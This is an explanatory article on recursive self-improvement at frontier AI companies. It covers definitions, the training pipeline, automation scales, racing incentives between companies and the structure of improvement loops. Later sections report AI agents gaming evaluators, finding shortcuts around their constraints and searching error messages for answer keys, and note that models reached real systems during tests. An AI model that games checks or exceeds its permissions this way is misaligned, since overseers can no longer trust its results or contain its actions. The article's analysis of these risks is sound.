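# Recursive Self-Improvement of Frontier AI Models Through Routine AI-Assisted Research

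## What is recursive self-improvement, and how is a frontier model built today?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps make a better system, which is then better at making the next one. The idea dates from the 1960s and was speculative for most of its history. It has become a practical subject because the companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) now use them to write code, run experiments and prepare the training of later models.

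"Recursive self-improvement" has no settled meaning. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds, "We are not there yet." *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, separates bounded self-refinement, where a system gets better against a fixed outside test, from open-ended self-improvement, where the system also changes the test or the machinery that produces the improvements. A company whose models do most of the research while its staff still pick the direction has not reached recursive self-improvement under Anthropic's definition, but may well have under the survey's broader one. Some of the disagreement about whether the process has begun probably comes from this difference in definitions.

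People often conflate three claims about AI's role in AI research. The weakest is that AI assists the research, which hardly anyone disputes. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes AI systems as increasingly integral to the research pipeline at leading companies.

A stronger claim is that better AI assists the research more, which is what makes the process recursive. Otherwise, companies would get only a one-off jump in speed, much as programmers did when they stopped writing in machine code. Supporting the claim requires comparing successive models on the same work. Some evidence comes from Anthropic, which gives each new Claude model the same exercise in speeding up training code. The results improved greatly within a year. Even if the claim is true, progress might not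 accelerate, since each further improvement may be harder to find than the last.

The strongest claim is that the process runs without people, which the field calls a closed loop. Nobody has shown this for frontier models. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) answer "not yet" and point to end-to-end research projects as the obvious gap. Between ordinary assistance and a closed loop are systems that Chen and colleagues call "human-on-the-loop", in which an automatic signal, such as a test suite, judges each change while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. Almost all the work they surveyed is of this kind, though they caution that outsiders see only the industrial practice that companies choose to publish.

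### From the ultraintelligent machine to the development process

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the classic version of the idea in a 1965 article, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion".

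The argument starts with a machine that already outperforms everyone, so it barely covers the earlier period, when machines are good at some parts of the work and poor at others. It also assumes that design takes only intelligence, leaving out the materials, experiments and time that a new design might need.

Around 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described a "seed AI", a program that could begin improving itself without being brilliant, as long as it could understand and rewrite its own architecture. (Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a related formal design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help.) In this picture, a single program edits its own source code, becomes cleverer, and edits the code again.

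Today's models fit this picture badly. A language model consists mostly of weights, an enormous collection of numbers that an automatic training procedure adjusts. Nobody knows how to make a model much more capable by editing these numbers by hand. To get a better model, a company changes the data, the training code, the practice tasks and the tests, and then trains again. In the present-day version of recursive self-improvement, then, a company's whole development process improves. "Self" is a loose word for this, since a Claude model that helps to build the next Claude stays the same.

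Anthropic's account of its history shows how such a process can change gradually. Until 2023, its staff wrote everything themselves. They then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 they used agents, models that act through software tools, to edit whole files. Agents now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. The account dates the final step, in which agents build and train models themselves, "20XX".

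### How companies make a frontier model

Anthropic divides the work of building a model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). Both kinds of work recur throughout the training pipeline, which is all the data, code, computing jobs and tests that turn a design into a finished model. The usual description of the pipeline as a series of stages is a simplification. Epoch AI, a research institute, considered sorting research tasks by stage for *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) but decided against it, because tasks like writing experiment code would appear under several stages and real training is much more tangled than the standard diagram.

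Data preparation comes first. Engineers gather text, code, images and other material, then decide which sources to trust, what to discard and in what proportions to mix the rest. Computers remove duplicates, filter billions of documents and score pages for quality, often using a smaller model to do the scoring. Companies also use existing models to generate new training examples.

Before spending a large budget, researchers run small experiments. Someone proposes a change, for example to the network's structure or the data mix, and an engineer writes the code. A cluster trains a few small models with the change and a few without it, and the researchers compare them. They usually repeat the test at several model sizes and extrapolate, because a change that helps a small model can have no effect on a large one, or make it worse. Researchers rely here on much of what people call research taste,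 which is skill in choosing which problems and experiments to pursue and which results to trust.

In pretraining, the big training run, software shows the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and adjusts the weights so that the right answer becomes slightly more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, on thousands of chips or more, for weeks or months. Computers do nearly all of the work, and people mostly monitor it. Epoch AI's list of their tasks includes catching problems in a run as they emerge, getting the run to train properly again, and keeping large clusters well used and quick to recover after a fault.

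A pretrained model can continue text, but it isn't yet very good at following instructions or completing tasks. Further training to improve these abilities is called post-training. In one common step, engineers train the model on examples of good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A task might be a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a software bug with tests that the repaired program must pass. People design the tasks and graders, with growing help from models, while computers produce and score the attempts. If a grader rewards something slightly different from what its designers wanted, the model will learn that instead.

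Throughout this process, staff evaluate the model by running it through benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with scores, and probing it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Computers can administer most tests and models can mark many of them, but people choose the tests, judge whether a high score reflects real ability, and decide whether to release the model. Each proposed change to the pipeline also needs an evaluator to determine whether to keep it. The evaluator can be a test suite, a model acting as judge, or a person. Chen and colleagues include the evaluator in their definition of self-improvement because, they argue, "better" has no meaning until an evaluator defines it.

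Deployment puts the model on servers that answer users' requests. Engineers keep the service fast and stable, and they use what they learn about its failures in the next round of development. The model also becomes an input to the pipeline that produced it, because the company's own researchers can now use it in their work, if they couldn't already (companies often use a model internally before they release it).

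### Computing power and software progress

Three inputs go directly into this work: research labour, data, and research compute, which is the computing power a company uses for experiments and training rather than for serving customers. These depend on investment, hardware and energy, which change more slowly. *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 forecast by Epoch AI, tracks those three alongside compute and data, and lists substantial automation of research as one of the few developments that could break the existing trends. Compute is perhaps the easiest of all these inputs for outsiders to check. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic calling it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

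Models improve partly because companies use more computing power and partly because they use it better. The second part is software progress: improvement in what a fixed amount of computing power can achieve, from better algorithms, data and code. If a new training method reaches last year's score with half the computation, software efficiency has doubled. Analysts often combine the two into a single quantity, effective compute:

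E = A × C

Here C is physical computing power and A is software efficiency. Because the two multiply, their growth rates add. If C and A both double in a year, E grows fourfold. The formula is a useful simplification, though some improvements help only at large scale and some abilities don't reduce to a single number. AI that writes code and runs experiments mainly affects A. C depends on chip factories, power stations and money, which faster programming does little to increase in the short run.

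### Why a large uplift can mean a small speed-up

Productivity uplift is how much more work a person gets done with AI help than without it. It is easy to confuse with the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI capabilities improve with AI help than without it.

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, of which staff spend four on coding and analysis and six waiting for training runs. AI help makes the staff's part four times faster, an uplift of four, so it now takes one week. The project then takes seven weeks instead of ten, and research moves about 1.4 times as fast. Suppose also that software progress and growing computing power had been contributing equally to the growth of effective compute. With software progress 1.4 times as fast and the growth of computing power unchanged, effective compute grows about 1.2 times as fast as before, which is a progress multiplier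 of 1.2.

The numbers are invented, and real projects are less orderly. Researchers start a second experiment while the first one runs, until the cluster is full, and a model that catches a bug before a run begins saves computing time as well as labour. The true gain may also be lower, because people with AI help take on work they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the effort, which adds more to output than to progress.

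Researchers disagree about how far apart the two measures are in practice. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. It has also estimated that doubling overall progress this way would take an uplift roughly ten times what it observes. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, disputes that estimate, arguing that a fortyfold acceleration of labour should far more than double progress and that about fivefold might be enough to double it. Part of the gap may come from definitions. Redwood's figure refers to help as useful as having every employee think and work five times faster, which is a much higher bar than employees reporting that they produced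 five times as much.

Access to a company's internal data doesn't settle the question either. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR studied the question from inside the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

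### A scale for automation

Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. It made its own list because O\*NET, a database that economists often use to study automation, is too vague about computer researchers to be of much use here. O\*NET breaks about 1,000 American occupations into tasks.

| Level | Epoch AI's term | Division of work |
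|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI is handy now and then for lookups, brainstorming or polishing text, but the way people work stays the same |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
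| 4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the task end to end, with "little or no human involvement" |

Anthropic adopted the scale in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which labels the levels AL0 to AL5. 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, relays the company's example of AL4. In it, a data pipeline fails overnight, and an engineer gives Claude the error report and asks it to fix the problem. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, reruns the pipeline, compares the results and writes up what happened. Anthropic put about a quarter of its research and development work at AL4 in August 2026, and none of the work it measured at AL5.

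The top level, AL5, allows some human involvement, since "little or no" doesn't mean none. It also describes a single task. A model could monitor training runs entirely alone while people decided what to train, which would be AL5 for monitoring but nowhere near a closed loop. A closed loop also might not involve AI doing all of today's research tasks at AL5. Epoch AI points out that AI systems might not need to write each other summary memos, and might make progress in ways quite unlike human research.

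The ratings are also subjective, as Epoch AI says of its own. Anthropic concedes that the distinction between collaborating and leading is partly a matter of judgement, which is a problem because much depends on that distinction. The ratings also don't measure speed. If a company is waiting for chips, it can move a task from AL2 to AL4 without finishing its next model any sooner.

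## Why do AI companies hand more of their research to AI?

A company can start recursive self-improvement without deciding to. A programmer may hand work to AI to finish a task sooner, and a team leader may do it to keep expensive chips busy, without either of them thinking about successor models. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, points out in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.

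### From autocomplete to agents that manage agents

Autocomplete came first. It suggests the rest of a line, and the programmer accepts the suggestion or keeps typing. It saves a little time for very little money, and nobody has to trust the model much because the programmer sees every line as it appears. A team that gave it up would lose little more than some typing speed.

Researchers now ask chat assistants questions they used to answer by searching the documentation or interrupting a colleague. They also use the assistants to do work slightly beyond their own competence, and this is how they begin to depend on them. A researcher who has spent a year writing chip-level code with a chatbot's help may not be able to maintain that code without it.

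With coding agents, an engineer can describe a bug, do something else for an hour, and come back to a tested fix. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude wrote less than 5% of Anthropic's code before the company previewed its agent, Claude Code, and 80% by mid-2026. Going back would now be hard. The software has grown at the agents' pace, so staff haven't read much of it closely and would have to relearn their own codebase before taking it over.

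One reason AI companies let agents run experiments is that training jobs finish or crash at all hours. An agent that can read the logs, fix the fault and launch the next job keeps the chips working overnight. Soon the team has more experiments running than its members could monitor themselves. If it stopped using the agents, it would have to hire people quickly or leave paid-for chips idle.

AI companies have agents direct other agents because researchers' attention is limited. A researcher can brief and check only a few agents at a time. Beyond that, the easy fix is to have one agent divide up the work, collect the results and write a summary for the researcher to read. To undo this, researchers would have to go back to reading all the agents' work, which was already too much for them. With this arrangement, fewer people can also explain why a project went the way it did.

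Each time a company hands more research to AI, people compare the new tool with what they were using a month earlier, and the new tool is usually better. A team or a single engineer often makes the choice, so no one may ever consider the whole sequence. Companies can still reverse course, and some have voluntarily delayed or paused particular work, but reversing gets harder with every step because they plan budgets and deadlines around the agents' output.

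### What a company gains

AI companies hand more of their research to AI partly because skilled researchers are scarce, while AI agents are easy to copy. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, AI policy writer Dean Ball notes that companies offer top staff packages worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, which he takes as a sign that a shortage of talent is holding them back. Companies also poach researchers from one another. Noam Shazeer, whose work underpinned the generative AI boom, left Google for OpenAI in June 2026 (The Information, 2026). Meanwhile, according to Epoch AI research summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did.

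That makes an hour of agent work cheap, though the total bill can still be enormous. *Anthropic's filing puts self-building AI at the threshold* (Linford, 2026) reports that, according to the company's stock-market prospectus, its internal use of Claude, valued at list prices, overtook its payroll in April 2026. (OpenAI's internal spending on coding agents has also soared.) Anthropic presumably pays less than list price to run its own model, but chips that serve its staff can't serve customers at the same time. Spending on this scale suggests that the company expects a large return, but doesn't show that it has received one.

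Companies also use AI to get more research out of their compute, which they would want to do even if they had plenty of researchers. An agent can speed up training code and catch bugs before they waste a run. Code that runs 10% faster lets a company run roughly 10% more experiments on the same chips. According to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, Google DeepMind has said that one of its models made its own training process more efficient.

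Companies also benefit from using their best model internally before they sell it. Staff can use it for research as soon as it works, while colleagues are still testing it and finding enough servers for the public release. Staff also report faults more precisely than customers do. While the model stays private, the company has a research tool that its competitors lack.

The prospect of self-improvement attracts investors and recruits. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up she co-founded, to lead work on self-improvement at OpenAI. But R&D World quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the faster self-improvement might take off, the more advantageous it could be to delay a stock-market listing.

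AI companies also hope that automated researchers will do safety research. OpenAI maintains that recursive self-improvement can help to align models with human values and intentions. The reasoning is fairly strong, because if AI speeds up the work of making models more capable, human safety researchers will fall behind unless they get the same help. But capabilities will probably benefit first, because safety research is harder to hand over. It is much harder to tell whether a model has the right values than to time a faster training program, and a model that does the checking may share the fault it is looking for.

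### A race between two companies

Companies would have all these reasons even without rivals, and competition gives them another. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). Their statement, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reprinted, describes both companies and countries as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

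A simple example shows how this pressure can work. Companies A and B share a market worth 10. If they automate their research at the same speed, each gets 5. If only one automates as fast as it can, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Each company that automates as fast as it can also makes a disaster more likely, which lowers both companies' expected payoffs by 2 each.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
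| **A slows** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **A races** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by racing whether B slows (6 against 5) or races (1 against 0). B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, even though both slowing would have given them 5 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The result depends heavily on how much racing harms the companies. In the example, a company always gains 3 in market share by speeding up. If its own racing harmed it by more than 3, it would slow down whatever its rival did. If racing did no harm, neither company would gain from a joint slowdown. The dilemma exists only between these two cases, and companies may well disagree about how much harm to expect. They also count only their own losses, while most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. A risk that both companies find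 tolerable could therefore be far too high for everyone else.

Repeated dealings can change the outcome. Suppose that both companies slow down each quarter for as long as the other does, and race forever once either breaks the deal. Let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight a company gives to the next quarter relative to this one. Keeping the deal brings 5 every quarter, while breaking it brings 6 once and 1 from then on. Keeping it is at least as good when

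5 ≥ 6(1 − d) + d, which simplifies to d ≥ 0.2.

Even a fairly impatient company would pass that test. Secrecy makes the test harder to pass. If cheating goes unnoticed for n quarters, the condition becomes dⁿ ≥ 0.2, so a company with d = 0.8 would keep to the deal if its rival could detect cheating within seven quarters, but not if detection took eight. A permanent lead is a bigger problem, because a threat to race later doesn't deter a company whose rival can no longer catch up. Recursive self-improvement makes such a lead more plausible, because the company with the better model also has the better tool for building the next one.

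Verification helps because it shortens the delay. If each company could see the other's speed and match it at once, the only possible outcomes would be 5 each and 1 each, and the choice would be easy. But counting a company's chips doesn't reveal how it uses them. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after tests indicated that it could have advanced hacking abilities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by about 59% the following week, while the computing power assigned to other models rose by about 17%, enough to offset most of the fall. An inspector who looked only at Astra would have seen a large slowdown, even though OpenAI's research as a whole slowed very little.

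A large lead can remove the dilemma. If A is so far ahead that racing by either company would shift only 1 unit of the market, a company that races gains 1 and loses 2, so both slow down without an agreement. But A has to know that it is far ahead, even though it can't see what B is using internally, and B has to accept that it can't catch up.

Some evidence suggests that companies would prefer to slow down together. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic wants the whole industry, Anthropic included, to be ready for a joint slowdown in case models start to build the next generation themselves. Several industry leaders joined a call to slow down in September. But companies risk little by making such statements while no binding agreement is on offer. The real contest also has more than two players, which makes cheating harder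 to spot and punish, and some of the players answer to rival governments.

### What the companies are aiming for

OpenAI has set the most specific goals. Altman said in a 2025 livestream that the company aimed to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, a date repeated in Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set a target of September 2026 for AI "research interns" that could meaningfully speed up its human researchers.

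In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had its AI research intern, which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the problems under this definition. OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and judged the result itself. It also cautioned that rapid self-improvement is not "necessarily an outcome we should pursue", and that whether to proceed should depend on human control and informed democratic choice. It kept its March 2028 goal but gave no date for meeting those conditions.

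Google DeepMind has been open about working toward self-improving AI but less open about when it expects to get there. According to the blogger jacobbrooke95 (2026), its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, spoke at Davos in January 2026 of "that self-improvement loop that we're all working on" and said it remained to be seen whether the loop could close without a human. Hassabis also said that Google was exploring whether models can keep learning after training ends. That would mean deployed models learning from experience, which is different from models taking over research work.

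In October 2026, Meta described an engineering use of AI, building its Forum software with agents running the development loop (Linford, 2026, *Anthropic's no-veto testers signal a shift in AI oversight*). Elon Musk went further in March, saying that humans were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" on improving xAI's Grok models.

Smaller organisations have their own reasons to pursue this goal. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, has opened a Recursive Self-Improvement Lab in Tokyo to redesign AI development with AI, partly because Japan has strong scientists but far less computing power than the biggest American and Chinese companies. Sakana wants methods that improve models with few trials, and hopes these will let other countries build competitive systems too. Competition can also spread the practice in this way, because countries with fewer chips have more reason to automate the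 search for efficiency. Sakana hasn't yet shown that such methods can make up for a large shortage of chips at the frontier.

Richard Socher, formerly of the search company You.com, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars for a start-up, Recursive Superintelligence. His pitch is that "AI is code, and AI can code." Another start-up, Discovery Loop, plans to use its automated research system first on its own AI architectures. According to FutureSearch, Discovery Loop's founders are Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, all senior figures from Google, which is supplying backing and computing power.

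Outsiders have little evidence beyond such statements. In October 2026, TIME described a report on these efforts as a "rare look" at how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are pursuing self-improving AI, under the headline *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026).

### Reasons to hold back

Agents that run experiments need access to code, clusters and credentials, so a mistake or an intrusion can do more damage than a wrong autocomplete suggestion. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic have already reached real systems during tests. In 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and resumed some other training under tighter security.

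The work is also unreliable in ways that are expensive to discover. Owen and Bye had agents try to find a new training technique as good as one from a recent human paper. With thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, the best attempts reached 15% of the human method's gains. Owen and Bye warn that AI will still generate claims that it can automate the research. Managers who read only the summary could be misled. Sakana reports similar problems with its own systems, including changes that passed benchmarks but failed in use and agents that found shortcuts around their constraints.

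Companies still have to review the work they hand to AI. At OpenAI, coding agents put in 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday, according to a company figure cited in *OpenAI's research starts compounding on itself* (Linford, 2026). If people reviewed that work as carefully as they review a colleague's, they would have time for little else. In practice they can sample it, rely on automated tests, or give the review to another model. The last option is tempting because it removes the bottleneck of human review, but it also removes some of the human oversight that made the earlier steps safe. The need for review therefore slows a company down only until it automates the review.

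Legal pressure has grown as well. By October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages and planned to subpoena third parties, and the European Union had opened its first AI Act inquiry into the two companies. The US investigation concerns harm to consumers, so it relates only indirectly to research automation. It might even encourage companies to keep powerful models in-house for longer, because consumers cannot complain about models that have not been released.

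### Dean Ball's case that automation will be gradual

Ball thinks none of this will stop the process. Early in 2026, he argued that automated research was unlikely to happen in one recognisable event and was, in an important sense, already happening. He describes AI research as largely finding optimisations, running experiments and building software around models. Much of that is software engineering, which models already do well, and he believes the companies when they call automation a near-term goal. He concludes that the debate should now be about how automation will occur, not whether it will.

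Ball concedes that models struggle with experiments that last several days and are often hopeless at coming up with interesting research ideas, but argues that they may not need such ideas. He imagines a company with 1,000 technical staff, of whom 800 look for small gains within the current approach and 200 explore new ones. Agents could multiply the efforts of the 800 and let the 200 test ideas that once would have required months of lobbying for staff and chips. People would still argue over who gets the computing power, and he expects that to be much harder to automate than coding.

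Ball's essay makes a better case that automation will be gradual than that it is inevitable. He asks readers to assume that substantial automation is near, which leaves little room for companies choosing to stop partway. A company could accept everything he says about software and still insist that people set the direction and read the results. Competition and the growing difficulty of going back are better reasons to expect that it won't, but both could change if companies could verify that others were also holding back.

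Gradual adoption could still have large effects. Ball starts from Dario Amodei's estimate that human researchers at a single company improve efficiency by about 400% a year. Automated researchers might raise that to 4,000% if gains grew in proportion to the number of researchers, though Ball thinks this unlikely. They might instead raise it to 800%, or only to 480% if people had already found most of the possible gains. He also suspects that most of the public wouldn't notice the early stages of an acceleration, because progress is already too fast for them to follow.

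## What would a model that rebuilds its own training pipeline consist of?

A model that rebuilt its own training pipeline would be one part of a larger system that produces its successor. That system also includes data, training code, practice tasks, tests, chips and, for now, many people.

Some notation makes the recursion easier to see. Call the current model M and its pipeline P. The pipeline produces the next model, often with the current one's help in writing data and grading answers:

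M′ = P(M)

The pipeline changes as well, through some procedure U for finding and accepting improvements:

P′ = U(M, P)

At AI companies today, U is roughly a research department with many agents working for it. If a better M makes U work better, the process is recursive. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also requires the system to revise U, its own way of looking for improvements.

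### The parts that can change

Scaffolds are the quickest part to change because changing them requires no training. *号称人类造的最后一个AI要来了，刷屏全网的RSI是什么* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, describes some typical repairs. An agent that keeps forgetting the conditions of its experiments can change how it takes notes, and one that keeps getting errors from a tool can fix the interface. A few research systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, edit their own scaffolds without changing the underlying model. Of the 1,250 papers in the survey by Chen and colleagues, 393 concern improvements that a system makes while in use, including changes to scaffolds, which makes this the largest category.

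Models also write and select training data. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on the post-training of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. According to 爱范儿, Sonnet tried more than 50 approaches in about 60 hours and ended up with only about 2,400 training examples. Training on these brought the early version's scores on a fixed set of alignment tests close to those of the released version.

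Models can also supply the practice tasks and scores for reinforcement learning. In self-play, one copy of a model sets problems and another tries to solve them, sometimes without any human-written tasks. Chen and colleagues count 340 papers on the wider category of systems that generate their own data, rewards or teaching signals, 69% of them posted in 2026.

AI changes a model's weights indirectly, by helping to run the training that adjusts them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) lists the previous version, 3.7 Flash, released three weeks earlier, as the model on which the new one was built. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* credits part of the progress to long-running agent loops designed to "recursively evaluate and refine the underlying models". This was a bolder claim than Google had made before. In May, it used the phrase "self-improvement loop"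 for two agents that built and played a game, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). Shunyu Yao, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the September model "one giant leap for RSI". But in its announcement Google also credits other innovations, including training on cybersecurity, and doesn't say how much the loops contributed, so outsiders can't judge Yao's claim.

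Agents can also rewrite the training algorithm and the model's architecture (the structure of its network). *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by bhavsarpratik, describes a loop called autoresearch that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set up, which ran 700 overnight experiments on his own training code. At larger scale, OpenAI used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to monitor and debug that model's own training, according to 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site. Anthropic calls discoveries that get more out of each chip "compute multipliers". In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, the company says that these build on one another and predicts that Claude will eventually find them "entirely by itself".

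The best-documented example of AI improving low-level computing code is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It uses Gemini models to rewrite programs and keeps the versions that score best. Google used it to improve a kernel involved in training Gemini. A kernel is a small program that carries out a single mathematical operation on a chip. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve made the kernel 23% faster on average, and its only information about the hardware was measured running times. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

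Google estimated that the faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by about 1%. A kernel that runs 23% faster needs about 19% less time, so if this saved 1% of the whole run, the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of it. Saving 1% of a frontier training run is still worth a lot of money, but a company needs many such improvements before its next model arrives noticeably sooner.

Evaluators can change too. Models grade other models' answers, write the marking schemes and check one another's grading. Chen and colleagues found 318 papers on designing or improving evaluators, and 82% of them are from 2026, a larger share than in any other category.

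Finally, AI can help design chips. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve simplified circuits for the specialised chips that run AI models. No model can benefit from this improvement until the new chips are manufactured.

### The loop, step by step

The same basic procedure works for most of these parts:

0. **People** choose the goal, the evaluator and the budget, and supply a starting version.
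1. Propose: a model looks at the current version and earlier results, and suggests a change.
2. Run: computers execute the changed version, which may mean compiling a program or training a model.
3. Evaluate: the evaluator gives the result a score.
4. Select: the software compares the score with those of earlier versions and decides which to keep.
5. Write back: the software stores the chosen version, and the next round starts from it.
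6. Repeat from step 1 until the budget runs out.
7. **People** decide whether to deploy the result.

AlphaEvolve follows this procedure closely. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it was applied to encryption code on Google's chips. A programmer supplies instructions, a first piece of code and a scoring program. The system samples earlier code from a database, asks a language model for a modification, then compiles and scores the result. Only correct, highly ranked programs go back into the database. The system keeps more than the single best program so that the search doesn't get stuck on one mediocre idea. It may maintain several separate populations, or keep the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

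Step 0 can involve far more work than its place in the list suggests. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. They often didn't know exactly what they wanted until they saw what the system did with their first description of it. In AI development, people also still decide which part of the code the AI should improve, according to an interviewee in Der Spiegel (2026).

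People control the budget because they allocate the chips, and an agent can't test even a good idea for a training run without chips. Axios reported in August 2026 that people also still validated results and oversaw the computing infrastructure for frontier models. Permission to deploy is the last control. Companies use improvements internally before they release a model, so internal use needs approval too.

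### How long each loop takes

Each part of the system improves at its own pace. The table gives rough ranges for one cycle and invented values for a worked example. It assumes cycles run back to back, day and night.

| Part | Usual time for one cycle | Value in the example | Cycles completed in 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Minutes to hours | 2 hours | 1,800 |
| Post-training | Days to weeks | 2 weeks | 10 |
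| Pretraining | Months | 4 months | 1 |
| Chips | Years | 3 years | 0 |

Suppose a full successor needs four months of pretraining, two weeks of post-training and two weeks of testing, or five months in all. If AI makes post-training and testing ten times faster, they shrink from a month to three days, and a generation takes 4.1 months. Pretraining, the slowest necessary step, would still take four months even if the other two took no time, so it limits the speedup to 1.25 times. Developing a new chip takes longer still, but it isn't necessary in every generation because a company can train its next model on the chips it has.

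The faster loops continue during the four-month pretraining run. In that time, the company can edit the current model's scaffold 1,440 times and put the model through eight rounds of post-training. By the end, its agents might be much better at research than when the run began, although the pretrained model underneath hasn't changed.

Fast loops can also shorten slow ones. If agents found a way to train twice as efficiently, the company could finish pretraining in two months instead of four. It could also train for the full four months and get a stronger model, which would speed up progress without shortening the cycle. Counting generations per year therefore doesn't measure progress very well.

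Companies can also overlap generations by starting one pretraining run before they finish testing the last model. This lets them release models more often, but a discovery made the day after a run starts may still have to wait for the next run. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes this delay in its mathematical model, as the time between an improvement in capability and the resulting increase in research productivity. Some of the potential gain is also lost in the pipeline.

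Google's 2026 releases fit this picture of fast and slow loops. The company shipped four models in its small, cheap Flash line in 106 days, but its flagship still hadn't appeared at the start of September, as Fortune noted. The delay may have had other causes.

### Why the evaluator is the critical part

A loop keeps whatever scores well, so if the test is imperfect, the system gets better at passing the test but not necessarily at the task. Suppose an agent has to speed up a program, and the evaluator checks the program's answers on 20 known inputs. A program that stores the 20 answers will pass and run fast. The agent doesn't need to understand that this is cheating, since a search over enough programs may find the trick by accident. More capable agents can look for such tricks deliberately. bhavsarpratik describes a system that searched its own error messages for answer keys.

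Chance can produce false improvements even when nobody cheats. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 changes that have no real effect, and the test score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 1,000 will typically look about 3.2 points better than the original. If the loop keeps it, the company has recorded an improvement that doesn't exist. A related problem is that good scores may not carry over to other measures. A Google team encountered this when it used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity to detect misuse. One job tried about 2,500 designs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how the team routinely checked results on held-out measures, then debugged why these lagged behind the scores that AlphaEvolve was optimising. The team also repeated each evaluation with several random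 seeds to reduce the noise.

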